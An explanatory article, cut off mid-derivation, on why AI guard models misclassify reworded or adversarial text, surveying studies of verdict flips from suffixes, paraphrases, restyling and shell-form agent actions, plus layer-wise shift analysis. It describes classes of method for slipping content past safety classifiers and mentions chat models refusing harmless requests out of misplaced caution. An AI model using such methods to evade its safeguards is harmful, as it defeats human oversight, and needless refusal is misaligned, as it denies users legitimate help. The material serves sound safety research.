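# Why Guard Models Fail on Adversarial Text: How Input Changes Alter Their Internal Representations

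## How a guard model turns text into a verdict

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, and this label is called its verdict. Companies that offer chatbots run guard models alongside the chat model, which answers users, and use the verdicts to block requests or answers that break a content policy. Small changes in wording can reverse the verdict even when the meaning of the request stays the same. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this weakness to the guard model's first stage, which converts pieces of text into vectors.

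### Where a guard model sits

A guard model can check the user's prompt before the chat model receives it, the chat model's response before the user sees it, or both. According to Meta's model card *Llama Guard 4 12B*, filtering prompts stops unsafe content before the chat model produces anything, while filtering responses gives the chat model a chance to answer a bad prompt harmlessly and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts lowered the safety violation rate more than filtering responses did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

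Labelling prompts and labelling responses are separate tasks, since users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained one model for both tasks in *Llama Guard*, and the wording of the instructions determines which task it performs.

Most chat models also refuse some requests without any guard. A refusal is ordinary output from the same weights that produce helpful answers, and it occurs because training has made an apology the more likely continuation. A guard model is a second network with its own weights, and its verdict goes to the surrounding software, which blocks the text or lets it through. A harmless response may or may not be a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A chat model that explains the command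 and one that refuses out of misplaced caution both produce harmless text, so a harm label cannot show whether the model refused. The paper's guard model outputs a separate label for refusal.

### The main families

Young (2025) compares ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and credits Meta's Llama Guard family with pioneering the approach. Inan and colleagues built the first version from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Lv and colleagues worked with Llama Guard 2 and 3, which have 8 billion parameters each. The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters, derives from a pruned copy of Llama 4 Scout, and accepts images as well as text.

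WildGuard (Rao and colleagues, 2024) is a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its training data of about 87,000 examples include many prompts that imitate real attempts to get around safety measures, some containing a harmful request and some a harmless one. For *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's ShieldGemma Team fine-tuned the Gemma 2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google's documentation, last updated in January 2026, still lists these models for text, while ShieldGemma 2 is a classifier for images.

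IBM's Granite Guardian reached version 4.1 in April 2026, according to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page. IBM fine-tuned it from an 8-billion-parameter Granite model as a direct replacement for version 3.3. It can judge whether a text is harmful, whether an answer is faithful to a source document, or whether a text meets a criterion that the operator writes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) introduced Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, covers 119 languages and dialects, and adds a third label, "controversial". One variant writes its label as text, while the other, Qwen3Guard-Stream, uses a small classification layer to label each token of the chat model's response as it is generated.

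All these developers fine-tuned a general language model on labelled texts, sometimes relatively few. Inan and colleagues trained for 500 steps on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, while the Qwen Team used more than 1.19 million examples. Much of a guard model's language ability therefore comes from its base model, and Meta warns that the base model's training data may also limit the guard's judgement.

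### From text to hidden states

When a 32-layer guard model like Llama Guard receives the Python question from earlier, the software first places the question in a template. Llama Guard's template starts with a task description and a numbered list of forbidden categories, followed by the conversation and then instructions to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. ShieldGemma's template puts the policy after the user's text and ends with a question about whether the text violates it. Granite Guardian 4.1 puts the criteria in a final message.

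A tokenizer then cuts the filled-in template into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The question itself might yield seven. The next step is a lookup in the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. If t is the token at position i and E is the table, the model starts with

h_i(0) = E[t]

The zero refers to the embedding layer, which Lv and colleagues number as layer 0. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard models, each row holds 4,096 numbers.

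The vector that the model holds for one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each of the 32 layers computes an update from the current hidden states and adds it to them:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) stands for the hidden states at all positions, and f for the computation inside the layer, which has different weights in every layer. Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so after layer 32 the hidden state is the original embedding plus 32 updates. The embedding's contribution stays in the sum unless a later update cancels it.

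The function f has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. From every hidden state the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, and with these stacked into matrices Q, K and V the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ compares each query with each key. Dividing by √d_k keeps the results in a moderate range, and the softmax turns each row of them into positive weights that sum to 1. What a position receives is thus a weighted average of the values at other positions. Each layer runs several such operations side by side. The feed-forward network then transforms every position separately, with no exchange between them.

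The weights sum to 1, so any weight that goes to added tokens reduces the weight left for the others. In models of this kind, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Llama Guard's list of categories comes before the conversation, so the list's hidden states are the same whatever the user writes. In the Python question, the token "kill" comes before "Python process", so its hidden state cannot take those words into account in any layer. The harmless reading can form only at "process" or later, for instance in the closing instructions, which come after the whole request and can draw on all of it.

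### From the last position to the unsafe margin

A language model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the final input position, the last-token state. For a guard model the next token is the beginning of its answer. An output matrix converts the last-token state into one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. In the original Llama Guard "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, and Inan and colleagues read the classifier's score directly from the probability of the first token. The difference between the two logits is the unsafe margin:

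m = z(unsafe) − z(safe)

The verdict is "unsafe" when the margin m is positive and "safe" when it is negative. If we consider only these two tokens, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), which is 50% at a margin of 0, about 88% at 2 and about 12% at −2.

Each logit is the dot product of the rescaled last-token state and a fixed vector for that logit's token. The margin therefore measures how far the rescaled state extends along one fixed direction, the vector for "unsafe" minus the vector for "safe". A change to the input can move the state in thousands of other directions without affecting the verdict, but if the margin starts close to zero, a small shift along this one can change it.

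The ShieldGemma team publish a close relative of the margin. Their model answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text breaks the policy, and they compute the probability of a violation as

(exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood of the token, T is a temperature that sharpens or softens the result, and α is a constant that pulls it towards one half. The team's benchmark results use α = 0 and T = 1, which reduces the expression to the formula above, with LL(Yes) − LL(No) in place of m. With this probability, an operator can choose a threshold other than one half.

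Which texts fall on either side of zero depends partly on the mix of training data. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples in training, compared with an even mix, moved some borderline texts from "unsafe" to "safe". They used this effect to label data by training models on different mixes and marking the examples on which the models disagreed as "controversial". A strict setting counts these texts as unsafe, and a loose setting counts them as safe.

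In some guard models, the state that determines the verdict is at a later position, within the model's own output. Granite Guardian, for example, wraps its "yes" or "no" in tags, and in its thinking mode it generates a chain of reasoning before the score. A guard model is a text generator, and its architecture does not restrict its answer to a label. IBM advises operators to use Granite Guardian only in its prescribed yes/no mode, because other uses may lead to unexpected or harmful output.

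### What the first layer holds

An embedding depends only on its token, not on neighbouring words. In Llama-type models it doesn't depend on position either, because position enters later, inside the attention step. The clean input is the text before an adversarial change, and the attacked input is the text after it. Any token that appears in both has exactly the same embedding in both. Similarly, "kill" has the same embedding in a threat as in a sentence about computer processes. At layer 0 the model has information about which words are present and their order, but it has not yet combined them, and harm depends mostly on the combination.

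A guard model cannot become reliable by treating small differences in the embeddings as noise, because changing one content word can change the correct verdict. The Qwen Team deliberately trained on pairs of similarly structured prompts, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake.

The template usually ends with the same token, so the embedding at the last position is the same for every request, harmful or harmless, clean or attacked. The representation shift is the difference between the hidden states of a clean input and its attacked version at one layer. At layer 0, this shift is exactly zero at the last position. From the first layer upwards, differences between the inputs can reach that position only through attention. Any difference at layer 0 must therefore lie at other positions or in an average over several positions. Some such difference is bound to exist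 because the two texts contain different words, so its existence does not show that it causes the wrong verdict.

### Kinds of adversarial change

Lv and colleagues tested three classes of change: inserted text, word substitution and sentence rewriting. The inserted text was a suffix, which leaves the words of the request and their embeddings unchanged. Because no position draws on later ones, a suffix also cannot alter the hidden states of the request's tokens in any of the 32 layers. It adds hidden states of its own and can change those of the template text after it, but the last position can still draw on the information about the harmful request.

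Word substitution replaces a few words with others of similar meaning. This changes a few rows at layer 0, and from layer 1 the effect can spread to every later position. Sentence rewriting paraphrases the whole request, which changes most of the tokens and often their number, so we can no longer compare the two versions token by token.

In each class, the attack exposes a failure only if the altered input keeps its harmful meaning. If a substitution removes the harm, "safe" is the right verdict. People do not always agree on whether a prompt is harmful. When Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each prompt in their test set for harm, the annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

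Fooling a guard model differs from jailbreaking the chat model behind it. A jailbreak usually means a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. When a guard model filters prompts, an attacker also needs it to label the prompt "safe", and if responses are filtered too, the chat model's response must also pass. Success at one of these steps is weak evidence of success at the others. The chat model may still refuse a prompt after inserted text has changed the guard's verdict to "safe", and an elaborate framing that gets the chat model to comply may still be labeled "unsafe".

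Developers also differ on whether a jailbreak attempt is itself a reason for an unsafe verdict. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category for prompts, and Granite Guardian has a jailbreak criterion, whereas Meta refers developers to a separate model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, to detect jailbreaks. Young observes that most earlier evaluations tested chat models rather than the guard models that protect them. Their success rates do not apply to guard models, because they count a prompt as successful when the chat model complies, whatever verdict a guard model would have given.

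## What tests of inputs and verdicts show

The simplest way to study a guard model's weakness is to change its input and record whether the verdict changes. A verdict flip occurs when the guard labels one text safe and another with the same meaning unsafe. At least one verdict must be wrong, so a tester can count flips without deciding which. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but the tester has to check that the change kept the meaning and know how often verdicts change when the input stays the same or changes only trivially.

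### Unfamiliar prompts and instructions

Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, including 935 that a guard should block and 510 that it should allow. Most came from public collections, but 145 were new, and many of these presented a request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. All nine guards for which Young reports this comparison did worse on the new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

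Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, against 7% of the new ones, so a guard that labels most texts safe loses accuracy on the new set even if its accuracy on each kind of prompt stays the same. Llama Guard 3 8B was right on 97.3% of harmless prompts and 21.8% of harmful ones. The share of harmless prompts differs by about 32 percentage points between the two sets, so the change in mix would lower this guard's accuracy by about 0.32 × (97.3 − 21.8), or 24 points, nearly all of the 26.2 it lost. The same calculation accounts for only 3 of the 57.2 points that Qwen3Guard lost. The rest could be because its training data contained the public prompts or similar ones, or because the new prompts are harder, and Young's data can't show which. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one prompt, a customer asks for a late refund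 because of a death in the family. Young expects a guard to block it, but a guard with an ordinary content policy could reasonably label it safe.

The public and new prompts are different requests, so the comparison contains no verdict flips. In a separate test, Young kept the prompts fixed and changed the template. Five guards labelled all 1,445 prompts under seven templates, six from particular guard families and one short generic instruction. Accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and 1.2 points for Granite Guardian 3.3-8B. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy fell 20.7 points, from 69.3% with its best template to 48.6% with the generic instruction. That best template was not its own, and the fall from its own template was 14.6 points.

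Young does not report a figure for noise, but the same guard's accuracy with its own template differs by up to 0.8 points between this test and the main one. ShieldGemma's drop is far larger than that, while the small ranges of the two steadiest guards may be mostly noise. Accuracy can also stay the same when verdicts flip, for example if a new template corrects 50 verdicts and makes 50 correct ones wrong.

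In two families the smaller model scored higher. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, and ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion and 54.7% with 9 billion. Young suggests that larger models may memorise benchmark patterns. A simpler explanation for Llama Guard is that the small model outputs "unsafe" much more often. It caught 57.6% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 36% of the harmless ones, while the larger model blocked under 3% of the harmless ones. Outputting "unsafe" more often raises the score in this test because 65% of the prompts are harmful. If harmful and harmless prompts count equally, the small and large Llama Guard models score about 61% and 60%, but ShieldGemma-2B still leads the 9-billion model by about 70% to 64%.

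Two guards sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B in 11.1%. These figures come from an automated count of long conversational outputs, a sample of which Young checked. In one case the guard adopted the persona that the prompt described. In another it gave a harmless explanation of how a firm verifies financial transactions instead of a verdict. Young hypothesizes that the base model's training as an assistant overrides the safety fine-tuning. The unsafe margin cannot capture this failure because the model outputs neither "safe" nor "unsafe".

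### Paraphrases without an attacker

Ordinary paraphrases are a milder test than attacks, since nobody searches for a wording that fools the guard. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used paraphrases to test a small and a large version of each of three guards, Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. They reworded only the chat model's response, not the prompt. Qwen 1.5, a 4-billion-parameter language model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about implicit hate speech. The same model then rewrote each answer several times and judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning. Each original answer and the rewrites that passed form a paraphrase set.

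The guard gives every text in a set a probability of being safe. A set counts as flipped if at least one paraphrase falls on the other side of 0.5 from the original. Depending on the guard, between 59% and 80% of sets flipped when the original was on the unsafe side, compared with 0.5% to 4.3% when it was on the safe side. Even among originals with a safe probability of 0.25 or less, where the authors call the guard confident, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that the guard labelled safe. However, this group includes originals near the 0.25 cutoff, which corresponds to an unsafe margin of only 1.1.

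These rates are higher than the chance that any single rewording changes the verdict, because a set with more paraphrases has more chances to flip. The check on meaning is also imperfect. On a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the Qwen model accepted met the authors' working standard of 4 out of 5. Its precision may be better on deliberate paraphrases, since most of them probably keep the meaning. But if it accepted a rewrite that softened a hateful answer, a change to "safe" would count as a flip even though "safe" was now the right verdict.

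Other tests used sets of refusals and agreements that people had written and checked. A refusal that only apologised received a safe probability of 0.98, but one that mentioned unsafe conversations received 0.41, so the guard would have blocked the second refusal. Llama Guard 3 8B gave nearly all reworded refusals an average score above 0.95. After some prompts, though, the score of a single rewording differed from the original's by more than 0.9. The rewordings cannot have changed the scores by softening harmful content, because none of the texts contains any.

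*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model restyle them as bullet points, news or narrative. People then labelled the restyled texts, and their labels agreed with the original ones in at least 99% of cases. In the narrative style, the share of harmful responses that the guard labelled safe rose from 0.50 to 0.70 for ShieldGemma-9B, from 0.02 to 0.12 for WildGuard, and from 0.12 to 0.36 for an older classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. For Llama Guard 3 8B it barely changed, from 0.04 to 0.02. With only 50 harmful responses, WildGuard's rise amounts to five texts, so only the larger changes are strong evidence. Llama Guard's small change here is consistent with its high flip rate in the paraphrase sets, because Eiras and colleagues counted errors on one rewrite at a time, while Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip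 if the verdict changed on any of several rewrites.

These paraphrases can flip verdicts even though nobody chose them for their effect on a guard. The sensitivity to wording therefore extends to texts that people might write anyway, and it affects harmless answers as well as harmful ones. A successful attack is weaker evidence of this, because an attacker keeps only the wordings that work and may have found a rare exception after a long search. Adversarial changes may therefore exploit a general weakness, though ordinary and adversarial failures could still have different causes inside the model.

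### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to remove the flips. Their method trains a guard to give every text in a paraphrase set the same score, and it needs no human labels. They first score the sets with the unmodified guard and select training sets, partly by how much the scores vary. They then add LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices attached to the model while its original weights stay fixed. At each training step the guard scores the n texts in a set, a rule turns these scores p_1 to p_n into one target p̂, and the loss is the average distance from it:

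L = (1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|

Training adjusts the adapters to reduce this loss, in four passes over the data.

Choosing the target is the difficult part. Training towards the mean of the scores sharply reduced flips, but it also lowered accuracy by about 1% on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses with human safety labels. The mean appeared to push scores upwards, towards safe, and a guard that calls everything safe never flips. The paper's own rule first converts each score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is the unsafe margin with its sign reversed, and then uses the quartiles to check whether the values are lopsided. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is near the less safe majority. The target is the 75th percentile if a few score much less safe, and the 40th if the set is roughly symmetric. The rule has no information about which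 score is correct, so if the guard misjudges most of a set, training can make it consistently wrong.

On BeaverTails, accuracy rose by between 1.2 and 3.3 points for five guards and fell by 0.1 for the small Granite Guardian. The reported drop of about 58% in flips is based on averaging the flip rates of three confidence bands equally, regardless of how many texts each band contains. At a single threshold of 0.5, the average flip rate for originals judged unsafe fell from 68% to 45%. For originals judged safe, the flip rate rose for five of the six guards, such as from 0.8% to 3.6% for ShieldGemma-2B. In styles not included in the training, such as legal language and pirate talk, flips from the confidently unsafe band fell for all six guards, and flips from the confidently safe band rose for three.

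Pinneri and Louizos link consistency to calibration, the match between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated guard is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. After consistency training, this error fell from 0.283 to 0.185 for Llama Guard 3 1B, a 35% drop, the largest in their main comparison. The error fell by less for the larger Llama Guard and both ShieldGemma models, and it rose for both Granite Guardian models, which had started with the best calibration.

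The authors say the link runs in both directions, but their evidence for the reverse direction is weak. They recalibrated the guards by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a positive constant T. This cannot change the sign of the log-odds, so every verdict at the 0.5 threshold, and therefore every flip, stays the same. ShieldGemma-2B's flip rate in the middle confidence band fell from 51% to 3% only because recalibration moved texts between bands.

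### The same action in another form

A program can change a text's form and check exactly whether the content has survived. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Kontext, did this for guards that check the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Benchmarks usually write an action as a structured record with a tool name and arguments, but agents that work through code may write the same action as a Python call or a shell command. The researchers' program converted the records into these forms and back, and all 6,764 convertible steps returned to the original tool and arguments. The user's request, the history and the correct label stayed the same.

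They also ran placebo edits, which should have no effect on a verdict. One adds a space at the end of the action, and another adds the definition of a code tool to the list of available tools without changing the action. Subtracting the flips under the matching placebo leaves the flips due to the new form. For Llama 4 Maverick, 6.8% of verdicts flipped under the shell form on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions hidden in an agent's data try to redirect it. About 4 of those 6.8 percentage points also appeared under the placebo.

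The table gives the results for the shell form on 1,220 AgentDojo steps, in percentage points. A false alarm is a harmless action that the guard blocks.

| Guard | Flips above placebo | Change in false alarms | Change in harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron (8B) | +43.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | +18.8 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent (7B) | +22.5 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard (7.6B) | +15.6 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
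| StepGuard (4B) | +1.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.6 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30B) | +1.8 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The first five are specialised guards, and the others are general models instructed to act as guards. Results for four of the specialised guards changed by tens of points, while those for the general models hardly changed. The errors were mostly false alarms, so the shell form made these guards stricter and did not help harmful actions get past them. TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of 868 harmless actions. It also caught more harmful ones, but its average accuracy across the two classes fell from 90.3% to 82.9%, so it became worse at telling them apart.

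These results don't establish that specialisation causes the weakness, because the specialised guards also tend to be smaller. They have at most 8 billion parameters, while the general models whose size the paper gives have 27 and 30 billion. Three of the specialised guards normally judge whole sequences of actions or plans, so their input had to be adapted. AgentDoG blocked 63% of harmless AgentDojo actions before any change of form. Of the two guards designed to judge single steps, TS-Guard changed its verdicts when the form changed and StepGuard did not. StepGuard's training included examples with the same context and different actions, which might explain its stability, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the responsible property.

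General models are not stable under every change either. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy that the model had to apply but kept the agent's behaviour the same. Three annotators checked that the reworded policies were equivalent. Across four smaller general models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the flips seen when an identical prompt was repeated. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no additional flips.

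### Noise floors and the standard wording

The noise floor is the rate at which results change between identical runs, and it varies between models. A guard that computes its score directly from the first token's probability does no random sampling, so its floor should be close to zero. A guard that writes out its reasoning first can reach a different verdict on a second run. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), resampling one such guard's reasoning five times at a moderate temperature changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text. If a paraphrase test of this guard flipped 3% of verdicts, that would be barely above the noise floor.

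Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured the floor for chat models, which is how often the safety label changes when the same wording is repeated. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models in the standard English wording and as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Another model, Claude, judged whether each response gave useful harmful content, and its judgements agreed well with a human annotator's on a sample of 185. They then sent the standard wording five times to two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The text of the responses often changed, but the safety label did not change for any of the 370 requests, which puts the floor at no more than about 1%.

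The effect of wording was clear against that floor. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests received a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses to 14.9% of requests in the standard wording, and no other form had a higher rate. Yet 27.8% of requests drew an unsafe response in at least one form. Different requests drew unsafe responses in different forms, so a benchmark that used only the standard wording would have overstated the model's safety.

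Rewording sometimes changed the request's meaning. The judge found the intent intact in 82% of the indirect questions and in 92% to 94% of the other forms. Counting only those cases lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changed meanings explain little of the effect. A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of a measured noise floor for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the largest effect. In a separate set of 250 harmless prompts, between 6% and 18% were answered in the standard wording but refused in another form.

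A guard benchmark with one wording per request has the same measurement problem, because it cannot detect verdicts that depend on the wording. These percentages, however, do not carry over to guard models.

### Why verdicts do not locate the error

A verdict flip shows only that the unsafe margin changed sign. Suppose a paraphrase moves the margin from 2 to −1. The new words' embeddings may have introduced a difference that grew through the layers. Attention may have given less weight to the decisive words, even though their embeddings did not change. Or the last-token state may still have distinguished harmful from harmless text, but along a direction that the output step does not use. All of these would produce the same verdict. Recording the score too would not tell them apart, because the model computes the margin only after the last layer.

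Removing parts of the input can show which text a verdict depends on. Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted the agent's stated reason for each action. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, this reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's detection rate for harmful actions by 4.4 points when the model also could not see the user's request, but did not reduce it when the request was visible. The model could evidently infer the intent from either the stated reason or the request, but the test does not show at which layer it did so.

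Successful retraining doesn't show where in the model the failure arose, either. Pinneri and Louizos suggest that consistency training makes a guard's internal representations more stable, but they measured only its scores, which could also become steadier through a change close to the output. A claim about the embedding layer requires measuring hidden states, as Lv and colleagues did for Llama Guard in addition to testing its accuracy.

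## How an input change spreads through the layers, and how the spread is measured

The attacked input differs from the clean input at layer 0, and the later layers determine whether that difference causes a wrong verdict. They may amplify it, shrink it, or rotate it into a direction that doesn't affect the output. A short derivation shows how these effects combine and which measurements could support the claim that the failure starts in the embedding layer.

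### The rule for one layer

Let h(l) be the hidden states of the clean input at all positions after layer l, and h(l) + d(l) those of the attacked input, so that d(l) is the representation shift. Suppose for now that both texts have the same number of tokens, as when one single-token word replaces another. Each layer adds an update f to the states of both inputs, so

d(l+1) = d(l) + f(h(l) + d(l)) − f(h(l))

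If the shift is small, we can approximate the difference between the two updates by J(l) d(l). J(l) is the Jacobian of the update, a matrix that holds the rate at which each number in the update changes with each number in the hidden states. This gives the first-order rule

d(l+1) ≈ (I + J(l)) d(l)

The identity matrix I appears because the layer adds its update to the old state, so the shift in the old state carries forward. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) applies the same approximation to almost the whole network at once. Its input change is random noise added to the embeddings.

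The approximation requires the response to be proportional to the shift. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports a test with starting points at a small distance r from a token's vector. The difference in later layers grew as r to the power 0.993, where exact proportionality would give 1. Replacing a word can move an embedding much further than the distances tested, so the result doesn't show that the rule is accurate for real attacks. The rule becomes exact for shifts of any size if J(l) is the average of the Jacobians along the straight line from the clean state to the attacked one, but the matrix then depends on both inputs.

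Only attention can bring the shift to the last position. If a_j is the attention weight on position j and v_j the value vector there, attention's output at the last position changes to first order by

Σ a_j Δv_j + Σ Δa_j v_j

The first sum applies the old attention weights to the change in values, and the second applies the change in weights to the old values. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) calls these the value pathway and the attention-weight pathway. In the first layer, the query at the last position is the same for both inputs, so its attention weights change only because the replaced tokens have different keys.

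### Growth over 32 layers

Applying the rule 32 times gives

d(32) ≈ (I + J(31)) … (I + J(1)) (I + J(0)) d(0)

Let ‖M‖ stand for the largest factor by which a matrix M can lengthen any vector. The length of the final shift then has an upper bound:

‖d(32)‖ ≤ ‖I + J(31)‖ × … × ‖I + J(0)‖ × ‖d(0)‖

Small differences in the gain per layer have large effects over this depth. If every layer multiplies the shift's length by 1.05, the shift ends up 4.8 times its original length. A factor of 1.10 makes it 21 times as long, and a factor of 0.95 reduces it to 0.19 of its original length. In practice, the gain varies between layers. In the test from *Chaos in reason*, the difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers.

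The product is an upper bound because each layer may stretch a different direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double some vector, so the product is 4, but the two together leave every vector unchanged. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the Jacobians of three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which Meta built Llama Guard 3 8B. They compared each layer's 64 leading output directions with the 64 directions that the next layer amplifies most, and found that the overlap was at or near the level expected for random directions. So when one layer stretches a shift as much as it can, the next layer will usually stretch it by less than its own maximum.

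A bound that uses only the size of each update is even looser, because updates can cancel. Emadi gives the example of a chain of layers that alternately increase and decrease a number by a fixed fraction. If the fraction is one tenth, this bound allows growth by a factor of 1.1 per layer, or about 21 over 32 layers. But each pair of layers multiplies the number by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so after 32 layers it has shrunk to about 0.85 of its original value.

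### Why published bounds do not predict a real model

Mathematicians usually express such limits as a Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which a function never moves two outputs more than K times as far apart as their inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In a language model they cannot be, because each layer first rescales the hidden states to a limited length. Bounds for this case exist. For attention in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived

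K ≤ √3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)^(1/2)

Here n is the number of tokens, R the greatest length of an input vector, V the value matrix, and A a product of the query and key matrices. The reported figures for two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, imply that ‖A‖R² is at least about 100. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and n = 100, the bound for one attention operation is about 1,700. If each of 32 layers had a bound of this size, the product of these bounds would have more than 100 digits.

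Measured gains are far smaller. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports that for one short prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest gain from the input embedding to the final hidden state was about 615, which is a factor of 1.22 per layer if spread evenly over 32 layers. The figures compared here come from different models, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

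The bounds exceed the measured values partly because they cover inputs that text never produces. Castin and colleagues' bound grows with the square root of the input length, and they constructed artificial inputs for which the true sensitivity grows at that rate. On real text, the sensitivity of most of the attention layers they tested grew more like the fourth root. Making a text 16 times as long therefore raises the bound by a factor of 4 and the measured value by about 2. In trained GPT-2, however, sensitivity could grow faster than the square root, apparently because the length of its input vectors varied with the length of the text. Normalisation also widens the gap. Emadi's bound for a whole layer includes a factor of 1/√ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At a common value of 0.00001 this factor is 316, but it applies only to states that are almost zero.

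More recent bounds account for how attention distributes its weight. If p is the list of weights at one position, the Jacobian of the softmax is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which multiplies a vector's length by at most one half, and by almost zero when a single token has nearly all the weight. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) built this into a bound and compared it with earlier ones on an image classifier with 196 input positions. The new bound was the closest to the true value, but it is still an upper bound for a single attention block. Low bounds at every layer would prove a guard model stable, but the bounds in these papers are high, so a guard that satisfies them could be either stable or unstable.

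### Growth relative to the hidden state

Even a measured increase in the shift can be misleading, because the hidden state also gets longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum after L layers has a length of about √L. After 32 layers this is about 5.7, so a shift that had grown 4.8 times would be about a sixth smaller relative to the state than at the start.

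States in real models can grow much faster. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that their average length in a small Llama model rose from 9.26 at the first layer to 941.86 at the last. In such a model, a shift would have to grow about a hundredfold to stay the same size relative to the state.

The size of a shift relative to the hidden state matters because attention and the feed-forward network both receive a normalised copy of that state, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains. The usual method in Llama models, RMSNorm, divides each position's state by its own length and multiplies the result by fixed weights. If a state doubles in length without changing direction, the next layer computes the same update. A shift of length 1 can turn a state of length 10 by almost 6 degrees, but a state of length 100 by only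 about 0.6 degrees. States at the same layer also differ mostly in direction and little in length, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which covers seven models from four families.

### When a shift changes the verdict

Call the vector for "unsafe" minus the vector for "safe" the read-out vector, and suppose for simplicity that its length is 1. If the clean margin is m and the input change adds a shift s to the rescaled last-token state, the new margin is

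m′ = m + ‖s‖ cos θ

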